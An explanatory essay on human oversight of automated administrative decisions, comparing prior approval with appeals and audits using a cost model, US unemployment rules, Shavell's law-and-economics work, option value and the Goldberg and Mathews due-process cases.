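# Prior approval and retrospective review in the oversight of automated decisions

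## What separates approval before a decision from review after it?

Public agencies, insurers and hospitals use software to decide whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether an insurer pays for a scan, or whether a pharmacist should query a dose. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats this as automated decision-making whether the software is a trained model or a list of fixed rules.

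An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or proposes in a form that normally becomes the decision. The definition includes proposals because a human signature can be a formality. In 2017, police in Durham, in northern England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, they frequently followed the tool. An adverse decision takes something from a person or refuses them something, such as a denial, a fraud finding or a demand for repayment.

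An organisation can try to catch wrong adverse decisions through prior approval, a check without which a decision cannot take effect, or through retrospective review, a check of an individual decision after it has taken effect. The easiest way to tell which one an organisation has is to ask what happens if nobody does the checking. If the official in charge of checking falls ill for a month and has no deputy, no decisions take effect under prior approval, whereas under retrospective review they still go out at the usual rate and remain in force.

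Retrospective review takes two forms, depending on who starts it. An appeal happens only when the affected person, or someone acting for them, asks for it. The overseer starts an audit, and usually examines a sample of decisions.

Delayed effect fits neither description neatly. An agency announces a decision but does not carry it out until a period for objection has passed. An objection can prevent the harm, as a refusal of approval can, but if no one objects, the decision takes effect without approval.

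### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a more exact version of the question "what happens when nobody acts?" to distinguish two common phrases in writing about automation, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". They complain that the image of a person in or on a loop hides what the person's action causes, which is what matters.

By their definition, a person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate. A person on the loop, whom they compare to a switch, can prevent, change or override a decision, but the process produces decisions by default without that person. An official who must approve each decision therefore helps produce it, while a supervisor is outside the process and can only correct its decisions.

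Baum and Laux test the distinction on a scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, which ranks automated systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux see this step, which the scale treats like any other, as a change of kind because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If an official ignores the screen, the decision is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

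The time allowed for a response doesn't determine whether oversight is prior approval or retrospective review. An official who signs after two seconds is still giving prior approval, since Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a necessary contribution, however routine. A supervisor who has a month to object is still conducting retrospective review. An observer can't always tell the two apart from a single case, because a supervisor who steps in is as necessary to that outcome as an approver would have been. The difference is that an approver is necessary in every case, while a supervisor is necessary only in those where they step in.

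Prior approval is not necessarily the better safeguard. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people in a corrective role who are prepared and able to intervene. In their view, someone who clicks "approve" on everything is part of the process and does not oversee it. They argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. The EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as the critical one, because a person can still prevent the harm. The two positions are compatible, since a supervisor with a veto also acts before the output takes effect.

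The taxonomy helps less with what happens after a decision. Baum and Laux divide supervision by time. Synchronous supervision can stop a decision before it takes effect. Asynchronous supervision, such as a weekly look at the logs, comes later and is meant to change the system's future behaviour, for example by adjusting its settings. Anticipatory supervision sets limits in advance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing oversight work, already uses this scheme and classes periodic review of a system as asynchronous. But an appeal, which reverses one past decision for one person, has no obvious place among the three. The distinction between gate and switch is also unclear in one case. Baum and Laux describe decisions that an organisation releases only after a batch review as a delayed form of synchronous supervision, but if the release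 depends on the reviewer's sign-off, the reviewer is a gate by their own definition.

Other writers use these terms more loosely, so a policy document that calls for a "human in the loop" may not require anyone to approve decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the phrase to people who take part in a system's operation in any of several ways, including giving feedback and labelling data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "in the loop" for a person who approves each decision and "on the loop" for one who intervenes in exceptional cases. It adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That person can oversee a very large system but learns of harm to individuals late.

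### One fraud finding under five arrangements

A woman in the fifth week of an unemployment claim in the United States might be accused of fraud when her state's software compares its claims with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of recent hires, and finds her name. The software concludes that she worked while drawing benefits and concealed it. Michigan's MiDAS system automatically sent such accusations between 2013 and 2015, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). What happens to the woman depends on whether a person must approve the finding before the state acts on it or reviews it only afterward.

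| Arrangement | Who starts the check | What the checker sees | What has already happened to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an official | The agency, in every case | The match, the employer's reply and her own answer | She has had to answer questions, but there is no finding against her |
| Delayed effect | She does, by objecting in time | The finding, the grounds for it and her objection | She has a notice of fraud, but the agency has collected nothing |
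| Appeal | She does, or someone acting for her | The file, plus whatever evidence and testimony she brings | The finding is in force and the agency may be collecting |
| Audit | The overseer, usually on a sample | The files of many claimants, hers perhaps among them | She may have repaid the money, with penalties |
| No check | Nobody | Nothing | The finding and its penalties stand |

American rules require the first of these for fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) requires state agency staff to make every fraud finding, because fraud depends on credibility and intent. The department's page for the letter still lists it as active, with no expiry date. An official may not simply countersign the match. A later set of questions and answers from the department, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation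 Overpayment Prevention*, requires the state to verify the match with a different source, such as the employer or the claimant, and a second database does not count. If the claimant's account conflicts with the employer's, the state must tell her of the conflict and let her reply.

The same guidance also covers her payments in the meantime. If the match turns up on a Tuesday in week five, the state must either reach a decision or pay her by the Friday of week six. She therefore keeps her benefits if no official gets to her file. The state may stop payment if she ignores a proper request for information, but her silence is not enough to show that it paid her wrongly in earlier weeks. The state can still use software under these rules. The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?* summarises a panel at which the head of New Hampshire's unemployment bureau recommended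 using AI to pick out suspicious cases for further investigation, which leaves the finding to staff.

States can largely choose when an overpayment decision takes effect. Unless state law forbids it, a state may start recovering the money as soon as it issues the decision, for instance by deducting it from the claimant's current benefits. It may also wait until she has exhausted her appeals or the time to appeal has run out. But where state law lets claimants ask the state to waive repayment, the U.S. Department of Labor requires the state to wait until the period for asking has passed or it has decided on her request. If state law sets no time limit for asking, the state must wait until the overpayment decision is final.

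For overpayments without fraud, the department accepts something close to level 6 of the automation scale. If the claimant does not reply to the state, the software may issue the finding with no further action by staff, whereas a reply brings an official into the case. The state must first have made a reasonable attempt to reach her, given her adequate notice and sought the information it needs, and the employer or another party must have supplied enough to establish the overpayment and its amount. The same program therefore requires an official's approval before a finding of fraud, but not before every finding of overpayment without fraud.

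An appeal can bring out more information than the approving official saw. The claimant may have a representative, testify, present other evidence and subpoena witnesses and records, and federal law entitles her to an impartial tribunal. Before the finding, the state only has to give her a chance to learn and rebut the information against her, without a formal hearing. Because the fuller inquiry happens only if she appeals, the department requires the written notice to state the facts, the legal basis, the possible penalties and how to appeal.

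An audit doesn't require the claimant to act, so it helps one who never opened the notice. But it may miss her case. If an overseer draws 500 files at random from 50,000 fraud findings, her chance of being included is one in a hundred. An auditor who finds a fault may also correct the software without correcting her case. Audits can also hurt claimants. The U.S. Department of Labor mentions its Benefit Accuracy Measurement program as one way states discover improper payments, and such a discovery can lead to a new decision against the claimant. The state then has the same duty to investigate and hear her before it decides.

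A state that takes federal money to run its program cannot lawfully go without any check, because the Social Security Act makes the opportunity for a fair hearing a condition of the grant. States usually have several of these arrangements at once, and a claimant can still appeal if an official wrongly finds that they committed fraud.

### The errors that a check is meant to catch

A wrongful action is something an authority does to a person but should not, such as labelling an honest claimant a fraudster. A wrongful inaction is a failure to do something it should have done, such as acting against a real fraud or paying an eligible person.

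Prior approval guards against wrongful action, but it can also wrongly delay action when the approvers fall behind. With retrospective review, the agency acts promptly, but its mistakes stay in force until someone finds them. Which is worse for the person depends on whether they are paid while they wait. The woman in week five already receives benefits, and the U.S. Department of Labor tells states to presume that she remains eligible until they decide otherwise. Delay mostly protects her, although the payments may add to what she owes if the finding later goes against her. A new applicant isn't receiving payments yet, so if an official must approve the first one, the applicant has no income while waiting. The Supreme Court considered both dangers in *California Department of Human Resources v. Java* (1971), where it required states to pay at the earliest stage that is administratively feasible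 once the worker and the employer have had an opportunity to be heard.

Errors also differ in how many cases they affect. A systematic error recurs in every case of the same kind because it comes from a rule, a data source or a model. For example, software that divided workers' quarterly wages evenly over thirteen weeks, which the U.S. Department of Labor does not allow, would show earnings in idle weeks for everyone who had worked only part of the quarter.

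An idiosyncratic error affects only one case. A clerk who types 900 dollars instead of 90 harms one claimant, but the next file may be correct.

### Why "prior authorization" is something else

In American health insurance, "prior authorization" doesn't mean prior approval of an automated decision. It means that a doctor must get the insurer's agreement to a treatment before the patient receives it, or the insurer may refuse to pay. If the insurer's software rejects the request, that rejection is itself an adverse decision. An insurer could require prior authorization for every operation it covers without having a person check any denial before it takes effect.

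Prior approval, as a check on an automated decision, would mean that a denial of treatment could not go out until, say, a physician had signed it. This differs from prior authorization, where the patient waits for treatment if nobody acts on the request. Without the physician's signature, no denial is issued, but the patient may still have to wait unless the rules let treatment go ahead in the meantime.

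The same confusion can arise over public benefits. Michigan's health department has begun using an AI tool to review food-assistance payments before it issues them, and a department official told state senators that it had reviewed 17,500 in three months, as Michigan Public reported. The review is meant to stop the state from overpaying. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked what prevents the state from wrongly withholding payments that it had properly cleared. The tool's review of a payment is not prior approval, although a rule that a caseworker must confirm each decision to withhold would be.

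## How does the time before an error is found change the harm it does?

Prior approval delays correct decisions, while retrospective review delays the correction of wrong ones. A simple model measures both delays on the same scale.

### A model of harm under approval and review

Suppose an organisation makes N adverse decisions a year and a share e of them are wrong. A wrong decision that nobody ever corrects does harm H.

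Under prior approval, officials catch a share c of the wrong decisions. The rest take effect, and each does harm H. The organisation also pays k to check each decision, right or wrong, and every correct decision has to wait for its check, at a cost w. If the decision stops a benefit, w is mostly money that the agency pays in the meantime to people who are not entitled to it. Adding these up gives:

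Harm under approval = N × [e(1 − c)H + k + (1 − e)w]

Under retrospective review, every wrong decision takes effect. Reviewers find and correct a share f of them, after t months on average. Each of these does harm m for every month that it stands, and some harm r remains after the correction. The other wrong decisions do their full harm:

Harm under review = N × [e(1 − f)H + ef(mt + r)]

Approval does less harm when the first total is smaller than the second. Dividing both by N and moving the errors that approvers miss to the right-hand side leaves this condition:

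k + (1 − e)w < e × [cH − f(H − mt − r)]

The left-hand side is the burden of checking and waiting that approval adds to each decision. On the right, cH is the harm that approval prevents per wrong decision, and f(H − mt − r) is the harm that review prevents. The time t before an error is found appears only in a term multiplied by f, so it matters little if review finds few errors.

The condition leaves out the cost of hearing appeals, which flatters review, and the correct decisions that approvers block by mistake, which flatters approval.

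In an invented example, an agency stops the benefits of 100,000 people a year, and 5,000 of these decisions (5%) are wrong. Each month without the benefit does $1,000 of harm. If nobody corrects an error, the person goes without the benefit for two years, so H is $24,000. For people who win an appeal, we assume that back pay does not undo any of the harm they suffered while waiting, and that another $2,000 of harm remains afterwards, perhaps from debts.

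Approvers who catch 60% of the errors leave 2,000 wrong decisions, which do $48 million of harm. Checking costs $50 a decision, or $5 million in all, and takes two weeks. During those two weeks, the agency pays $500 each to the 95,000 people whose benefits it was right to stop, which adds $47.5 million. The harm, checking and payments total $100.5 million.

Suppose the agency relies on appeals instead. If 10% of the 5,000 people wrongly treated appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed after six months, the tribunal corrects 400 decisions and never corrects the other 4,600. The uncorrected decisions do $110.4 million of harm and the corrected ones $3.2 million, for a total of $113.6 million, slightly more than under prior approval.

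### What changes the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Harm under approval | Harm under appeals | Less harm under |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.5m | $113.6m | Approval |
| Approvers catch 80% of errors | $76.5m | $113.6m | Approval |
| Approvers catch 40% of errors | $124.5m | $113.6m | Appeals |
| 20% of those wrongly treated appeal | $100.5m | $107.2m | Approval |
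| 50% of those wrongly treated appeal | $100.5m | $88.0m | Appeals |
| Appeals take 1 month | $100.5m | $111.6m | Approval |
| Appeals take 12 months | $100.5m | $116.0m | Approval |
| Approval takes 1 month | $148.0m | $113.6m | Appeals |

Faster appeals barely help, because only 400 people benefit from them. Even if the tribunal corrected those 400 cases instantly and they did no harm, the total harm would still be $110.4 million. Speed becomes more valuable as more people appeal. If half of those wrongly treated appealed, cutting the wait from six months to one would save $10 million instead of $2 million.

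A change in either the catch rate or the appeal rate can reverse the result. With the other figures unchanged, approval does less harm than appeals only if approvers catch more than about 49% of errors. Appeals do less harm than approval once more than about 30% of wrongly treated people appeal.

Delay does far more harm in the approval queue than in the appeal queue. An extra month in the approval queue holds up 95,000 correct decisions and costs $95 million, while an extra month in the appeal queue costs 400 people $1,000 each, or $0.4 million. In this example, prior approval loses its advantage once the check takes longer than about 19 days.

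That conclusion depends on counting a dollar overpaid as equal in harm to a dollar's worth of hardship. Many people would dispute this, since the overpaid money still goes to someone who can use it. If the agency counted overpayments at a tenth of their value, approvers would need to catch only about 13% of errors for approval to do less harm.

The harm of waiting falls on new applicants. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main American disability benefits, took an average of 194.7 days to process an initial disability claim between October 2025 and April 2026. These were ordinary claims rather than automated decisions awaiting approval, but they show how long people can wait when an agency must finish its work on every claim. If the agency had added another check to every claim, people with valid claims would have waited even longer.

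### The stages of detection delay

Detection delay is the time from when a wrong decision takes effect to when someone who can correct it learns that it is wrong. If the decision is appealed, the delay usually ends when the tribunal rules. Several steps have to happen before the ruling, and any of them can stall.

The affected person first has to notice the decision. A claimant may see that her bank balance is short before she opens the agency's letter, or she may never open it. She then has to understand the decision well enough to see that it is wrong. If the agency writes that her earnings do not match its records, she may know that she did not work that month but not know which record shows otherwise.

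Next she has to complain, usually to the agency before she can go to a judge. An American who is refused disability benefits has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. A different examiner and medical team in the same office then review the claim. The claimant can normally request a hearing only after that review. The deadline limits how long this stage can last, but if the claimant misses it, an error that would have been found late may never be corrected.

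Agencies measure the hearing and ruling stages best. In the United States, the Social Security Administration took an average of 266 days to process a disability hearing between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 285 days in the same months a year earlier and 357 the year before that. AARP's *What happens at a Social Security disability hearing* explains that this figure covers the time from the hearing request to the decision. It therefore leaves out the initial claim and the reconsideration. A claimant who took the full 60 days to complain and then waited 266 days for a hearing decision would have spent almost 11 months, not counting the reconsideration.

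British waits are similar, but they are getting longer. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the official statistics, reports that social security and child support appeals disposed of between April and June 2026 took a mean of 37 weeks, three weeks more than a year earlier. At the start of 2013, social security appeals took 18 weeks on average, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute. The British count runs from the tribunal's receipt of the appeal to its final disposal, according to a justice minister's answer to Parliament published in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It includes appeals that end without a hearing, which were about a third of the total in the latest quarter. The 37-week and 266-day averages therefore do not measure quite the same thing. Neither average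 separates automated decisions from others.

An average over finished cases can also understate the wait for someone who appeals today. From April to June 2026, the British tribunal received 46,000 social security and child support appeals and closed 31,000. It had 129,000 open at the end of June, though *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* warns that this figure may be about 5,000 too high. At that pace, the tribunal would need about a year to clear the open cases even if no new ones arrived.

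Waits have been much longer than this. In *Social Security Disability* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined appeals of decisions on disability benefits. It found that the median wait for people who appealed reached 839 days for claims filed in fiscal year 2015, as reported in Nextgov's *110,000 Americans Died Waiting for Social Security Disability Benefits in Last Decade* (2020). About 48,000 people, or 1.3% of those appealing, filed for bankruptcy while they waited for a final decision between fiscal years 2014 and 2019. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 109,725 people, or 1.2%, died before receiving one.

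These figures don't show how many of the deaths and bankruptcies the wait caused. Disability applicants tend to be seriously ill or to have very low earnings, as Nextgov notes, so some would have died or gone bankrupt anyway. Some of the denials were also correct. But the bankruptcies suggest a weakness in the model, which assumes that each month does the same harm. Someone with savings may get through two months without income and lose their home in the third. A shorter wait helps that person much more if the ruling arrives before the savings run out, and a later ruling can't undo all of the harm.

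### Errors that repeat during the delay

In the model, 5,000 decisions a year are wrong however long the appeals take. This is reasonable for errors specific to one case, but a systematic error keeps producing wrong decisions until someone fixes its cause.

If a single fault causes all 5,000 errors in the invented example, the agency issues about 417 wrong decisions each month until it repairs the fault. Suppose the first person affected appeals at once, and the agency repairs the software on the day she wins. The table shows how many people the agency has wrongly treated by then.

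| Time from first error to repair | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 417 |
| 6 months | 2,500 |
| 37 weeks, the recent British average | about 3,550 |
| 266 days, the recent American average for hearings | about 3,640 |
| 839 days, the American median for claims filed in fiscal 2015 | about 11,500 |

In practice the delay would be longer. The first person affected may not appeal, and a ruling in her favour does not fix the software. Someone at the agency has to recognise that the same fault affects other people, trace it to a rule or a data source, fix it and find the earlier cases. Later victims also have to notice the error, understand it and complain, unless the agency reopens their cases itself.

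Delay adds much more harm here than it did in the appeal queue. With the original figures, each wrong decision does an average of $22,720 of harm under appeals, so an extra month before the fault is repaired adds about $9.5 million. An extra month's wait for the 400 successful appellants adds $0.4 million. An agency would reduce harm from delay more by finding faults early than by only speeding up hearings.

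An audit can help by finding errors before anyone complains. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong decision, although the auditor must still recognise it. Approvers can also discover a fault within days if they report the errors they keep rejecting.

### Shavell's comparison of regulation and liability

Economists have long studied a similar choice in accident law. The state can require precautions before anyone is hurt, as with fire-safety rules, or make people pay for harm after they cause it. Four factors decide which is better, according to Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*:

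- whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm;
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it better than the state does, because the threat of paying leads them to choose suitable precautions themselves. Inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both weaken that threat. To show by how much, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considered a party that spends x on precautions. An accident then happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. Society wants the party to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. But if victims sue only with probability q and the party has assets y, it minimises

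x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The party takes precautions as if the harm were only q × min(h, y). Regulation does not depend on this incentive, but it has its own weakness. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot see each party's circumstances and must set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for low-risk parties and too lax for high-risk ones. Regulation is better if q or y is low enough, or if the parties present similar risks. Otherwise liability is better, although using both often does better than either alone.

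A low q weakens an agency's financial reason to prevent errors. If the invented agency had to compensate people for the full harm of its errors but did so in only 8% of cases, it would expect to pay $1,920 for an error that does $24,000 of harm. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one.

Running costs favour waiting for complaints. Shavell (2003) points out in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurdly expensive, whereas a fence around a reservoir may cost less than catching polluters. Prior approval in the invented example is closer to the officer in every car, because officials check 100,000 decisions to stop 3,000 errors, or about 33 checks for each error. If only people with good reason to complain appeal, the tribunal needs 500 hearings to correct 400 errors.

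The best argument for review on complaint is that people who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes this argument about courts. An appeals process uses that knowledge, and it costs little because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases. A claimant accused of working while on benefits knows whether she worked, but she may not know that the software spread her wages over weeks when she didn't work.

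Appeals also differ from accident law in how strongly they deter errors. Liability is meant to change behaviour before an accident by making the injurer pay for the harm, but a tribunal that reverses a denial usually gives the claimant only what the agency should have paid. An agency that expects this loses little by wrongly denying a claim, and it keeps the money whenever nobody appeals.

Shavell gives liability an advantage because the party causing the risk knows more about it than the regulator does. But an agency that relies on software does not necessarily know which of its decisions are wrong, and an approver with the file open may know more. Software also often shares the regulator's weakness of applying a single standard to people in different circumstances.

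Most dangerous acts harm nobody, so a legal system that waits for harm avoids examining many harmless cases. Shavell suggests that courts would otherwise face at least a thousand times as many cases. Wrong adverse decisions, however, usually harm someone. An appeal system saves money mainly because most people do not complain, and some of those people have suffered harm that the system will never examine.

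Shavell's concern about defendants who cannot pay rarely applies to governments or large insurers. The closest equivalent in their case is harm that money cannot repair.

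## Which harms can a later correction not repair?

When a tribunal overturns a wrong decision, the agency has to return what it took or pay what it refused. How much harm this repairs depends on what happened to the person in the meantime.

A later correction sometimes repairs nearly all of the harm. If a pensioner's benefit arrives two months late but he can live on savings until then, he is back where he started once the agency pays the arrears with interest.

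A harm is irreversible if reversing the decision does not undo it. If a woman loses her rented flat because her benefit stopped, paying her the missed benefit later will not get the flat back, since someone else now lives there. Money could still compensate for much of the loss by covering the move, a deposit and the higher rent on a similar flat, but it would do less for a child who had to change schools.

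Some irreversible harm is also non-compensable, meaning that money paid later does not make up for it. A man wrongly jailed for six months may receive a large award, but he doesn't get the six months back. If someone dies after an insurer wrongly refuses to cover treatment, any compensation goes to other people.

Harm that money could repair may still go uncompensated, because a successful appeal usually gets the woman her arrears but nothing for the flat.

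In the earlier model of approval and review, r stood for the harm that remains after a correction. Correcting an error after t months prevents H − mt − r of harm. If the person has already died, the correction prevents almost no harm, so finding more such errors helps only if reviewers find them sooner.

### How a reversible decision causes irreversible harm

When an agency stops a benefit, the recipient may miss a rent payment, fall into arrears and then lose her home. The agency can easily restart the benefit later, but it cannot undo the loss of the home.

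Suppose her landlord evicts her after three months without the benefit. Losing her home does $40,000 of harm, on top of the $1,000 for each month without the benefit. An appeal that succeeds after two months limits the total harm to $2,000, while one that succeeds after four months leaves it at $44,000. Cutting the wait from four months to two therefore prevents $42,000 of harm, compared with only $2,000 for cutting it from twelve months to ten.

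Justice Brennan described a chain like this in his dissent in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a disabled worker whose benefits had stopped. Relying on what the lawyers told the Court, Brennan wrote that a lender foreclosed on the Eldridge home, that the family's furniture was repossessed, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Demands for repayment can start the same kind of chain, as they did for Dutch families when the tax authority reclaimed their childcare benefits.

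Losing one benefit can also mean losing another. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that New Yorkers whom officials found ineligible for welfare might also lose state-financed medical care, and that people who must concentrate on finding food and shelter are less able to fight the decision. The harm therefore makes its own correction less likely, which in the model would lower f, the share of errors that review corrects, when each correction matters most.

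An agency that wants to act first and review later should therefore ask what the person will have lost by the time a correction arrives. During the same three-month interruption, one recipient may lose some savings and another her home, and the agency's software may have no data that distinguishes them.

### The value of waiting for information

Economists studying the environment developed a general argument for delaying irreversible acts. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry the same year introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, or simply option value. It is the value of information that a decision-maker can still use because they have not yet acted irreversibly.

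The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. The owner knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest's species and genetic material are worth. The owner can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but clearing it now rules out preserving it. Comparing only clearing the forest now with preserving it forever leaves out the benefit of learning more before deciding.

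The same argument applies to stopping a benefit. Suppose software reports that a woman is ineligible, and such reports are right 90% of the time. Her claim has a year to run. In three months, the agency will receive payroll records that show whether she is eligible, but if it stops the benefit today, she will have lost her home by then. The harms of going without the benefit and of losing a home have the same values as before, and each month's payment to an ineligible person counts as a loss of $1,000.

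| Choice today | Loss if she is ineligible (90%) | Loss if she is eligible (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now, and restore the benefit if the records clear her | $0 | $43,000 | $4,300 |
| Pay for the whole year regardless | $12,000 | $0 | $10,800 |
| Pay for three months, then follow the records | $3,000 | $0 | $2,700 |

If the agency considered only the first two choices, it would stop the benefit. Waiting for the records is better than either. It costs $2,700 in expected overpayments, but it avoids the small chance of making an eligible woman homeless.

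If the woman had enough savings to keep her home, stopping the benefit first would be much better. The expected harm from stopping would be 10% of $3,000, or $300, compared with $2,700 from waiting. Waiting would also be a mistake if the records were never going to arrive. The expected loss would then be $5,200 if the agency stopped the benefit today for good, and $7,600 if it paid for three months and then stopped, still not knowing whether she was eligible.

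Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in a form that separates the value of the information from the cost of waiting for it. If a and b are the values of the two choices available in the second period, the option value is:

E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

E means the average over the possible cases. The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns the facts and then makes the better choice in each case. The second is the average result of making whichever single choice is better on average. In the example, after three months, the agency makes no error if it has the records. Without them, its best choice would be to stop the benefit, with an expected loss of $4,900, so the option value is $4,900.

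Option value can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information. As Fisher points out, it also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so an agency that cares only about its average loss still has a reason to wait.

Waiting also has a cost, so a positive option value doesn't by itself make waiting the right choice. In this example, waiting does less harm than stopping first only if more than about 6.5% of the software's reports are wrong. At 5%, the error rate in the invented agency discussed earlier, stopping first would cost $2,150 on average and waiting $2,850. At that rate, waiting would be better only if losing a home did more than $54,000 of harm, rather than the $40,000 assumed here.

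There is some evidence that people reason this way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) gave subjects two successive choices, the first framed as a portfolio decision and the second as an investment. The experiment strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before the second choice will make a less irreversible first choice.

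Economists have found it harder to measure how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions of valuation did. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the value of being able to learn more first was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvements. Neither study concerned public benefits, so an agency would have to estimate its own error rate, the harm from a wrong decision and how soon better evidence would arrive.

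### A hearing before welfare stops

A similar argument appears in American constitutional law under the Due Process Clauses, which forbid the government to take a person's property without fair procedures. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City residents challenged the way the city ended their welfare. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs.

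Officials already had to approve each termination. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with him, and a supervisor had to agree with the recommendation. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the termination, the city stopped the aid immediately. The recipient could have a full hearing afterwards and would receive all the aid he had missed if he won.

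The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough, even with back pay, because stopping welfare could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The city had to offer a hearing before stopping payments. Recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer if they wanted one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the original determination.

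The Court accepted that the city would probably never recover money it paid to ineligible people during the wait, since few of them would have anything the city could collect. But it gave more weight to the risk that an eligible person would have nothing to live on. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people officials believed were ineligible, including some who had committed fraud.

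The hearing the Court required is closer to delayed effect than to prior approval, because it takes place only if the recipient wants it, and someone who does not respond to the notice can lose the benefit without one. New York's officials gave prior approval, but the Court did not accept their reading of a file as a substitute for hearing the recipient.

### Disability benefits and the three factors

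Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and the state agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then told him it believed he had recovered. He disagreed in writing, but his benefits stopped. He then went to court, arguing that he was entitled to the kind of hearing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* required.

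Writing for the majority, Powell ruled against him and set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take away that interest, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

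These three factors correspond roughly to the quantities in the model of approval and review. The first, the private interest, is the harm done by a wrong decision. The second covers the error rate and the share of errors that a check would catch, and the third includes the cost of checking and of paying people in the meantime. But Powell did not put numbers on the factors, and he wrote that financial cost alone could not settle the matter.

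On the first factor, Powell reasoned that Eldridge would receive full back pay if he won, so his only interest was in uninterrupted income. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and a worker who lost them might have savings, a spouse's earnings or other public assistance. Powell conceded that disabled workers could seldom find even temporary work, and that more than a year passed between the end of benefits and a decision after a hearing. He wrote that the hardship could be significant, but that a disabled worker's need was "likely to be less" than a welfare recipient's.

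On the second factor, Powell thought medical reports could be assessed more reliably on paper than the disputed personal facts common in welfare cases. The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Those who wanted earlier hearings pointed out that 58.6% of appeals against reconsideration decisions succeeded, while the government calculated an overall reversal rate of 3.3%. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the agency had been wrong on the evidence it had at the time.

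On the third, he expected that most recipients would ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until it took place, and that the government would recover little of what it paid to those who then lost. In a programme with limited funds, he added, those payments might ultimately leave less for deserving claimants.

Brennan called Powell's view of the hardship speculative. He argued that because Congress had chosen to pay disabled workers without testing their need, the Court should presume that they needed the money. He also rejected the argument that a worker could rely on other assistance.

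The financial data before the Court support Brennan's concern. In 1965, disabled workers' families had a median annual income of $2,836 and median liquid assets, such as cash and shares, of $940. Those assets equalled about four months of income, while an appeal took more than a year. Powell cited these figures in a footnote. He also noted that about 480,000 of roughly two million disabled workers received Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people in need, and could have a hearing before that benefit stopped. This gave some protection to the poorest disabled workers, but not to someone just above the eligibility limit who had high rent and few savings.

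Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the three factors more fundamentally, arguing that Powell had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process is meant to protect. On this view, even with a better estimate of Eldridge's losses, the Court would still have needed to explain why people should have a say in decisions about them.

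### An automated termination

Suppose a state's software finds a woman's name in a wage database, calculates that she earned too much for a disability benefit and stops the benefit without anyone reading her file. *Mathews v. Eldridge* supports the state less than it may seem to, because people reviewed Eldridge's case before his benefits stopped, although he had not had a hearing. A physician and a non-medical evaluator considered the case, an examiner at the Social Security Administration reviewed their conclusion, and Eldridge had a chance to respond. Justice Powell relied on these steps when he decided that a hearing could wait.

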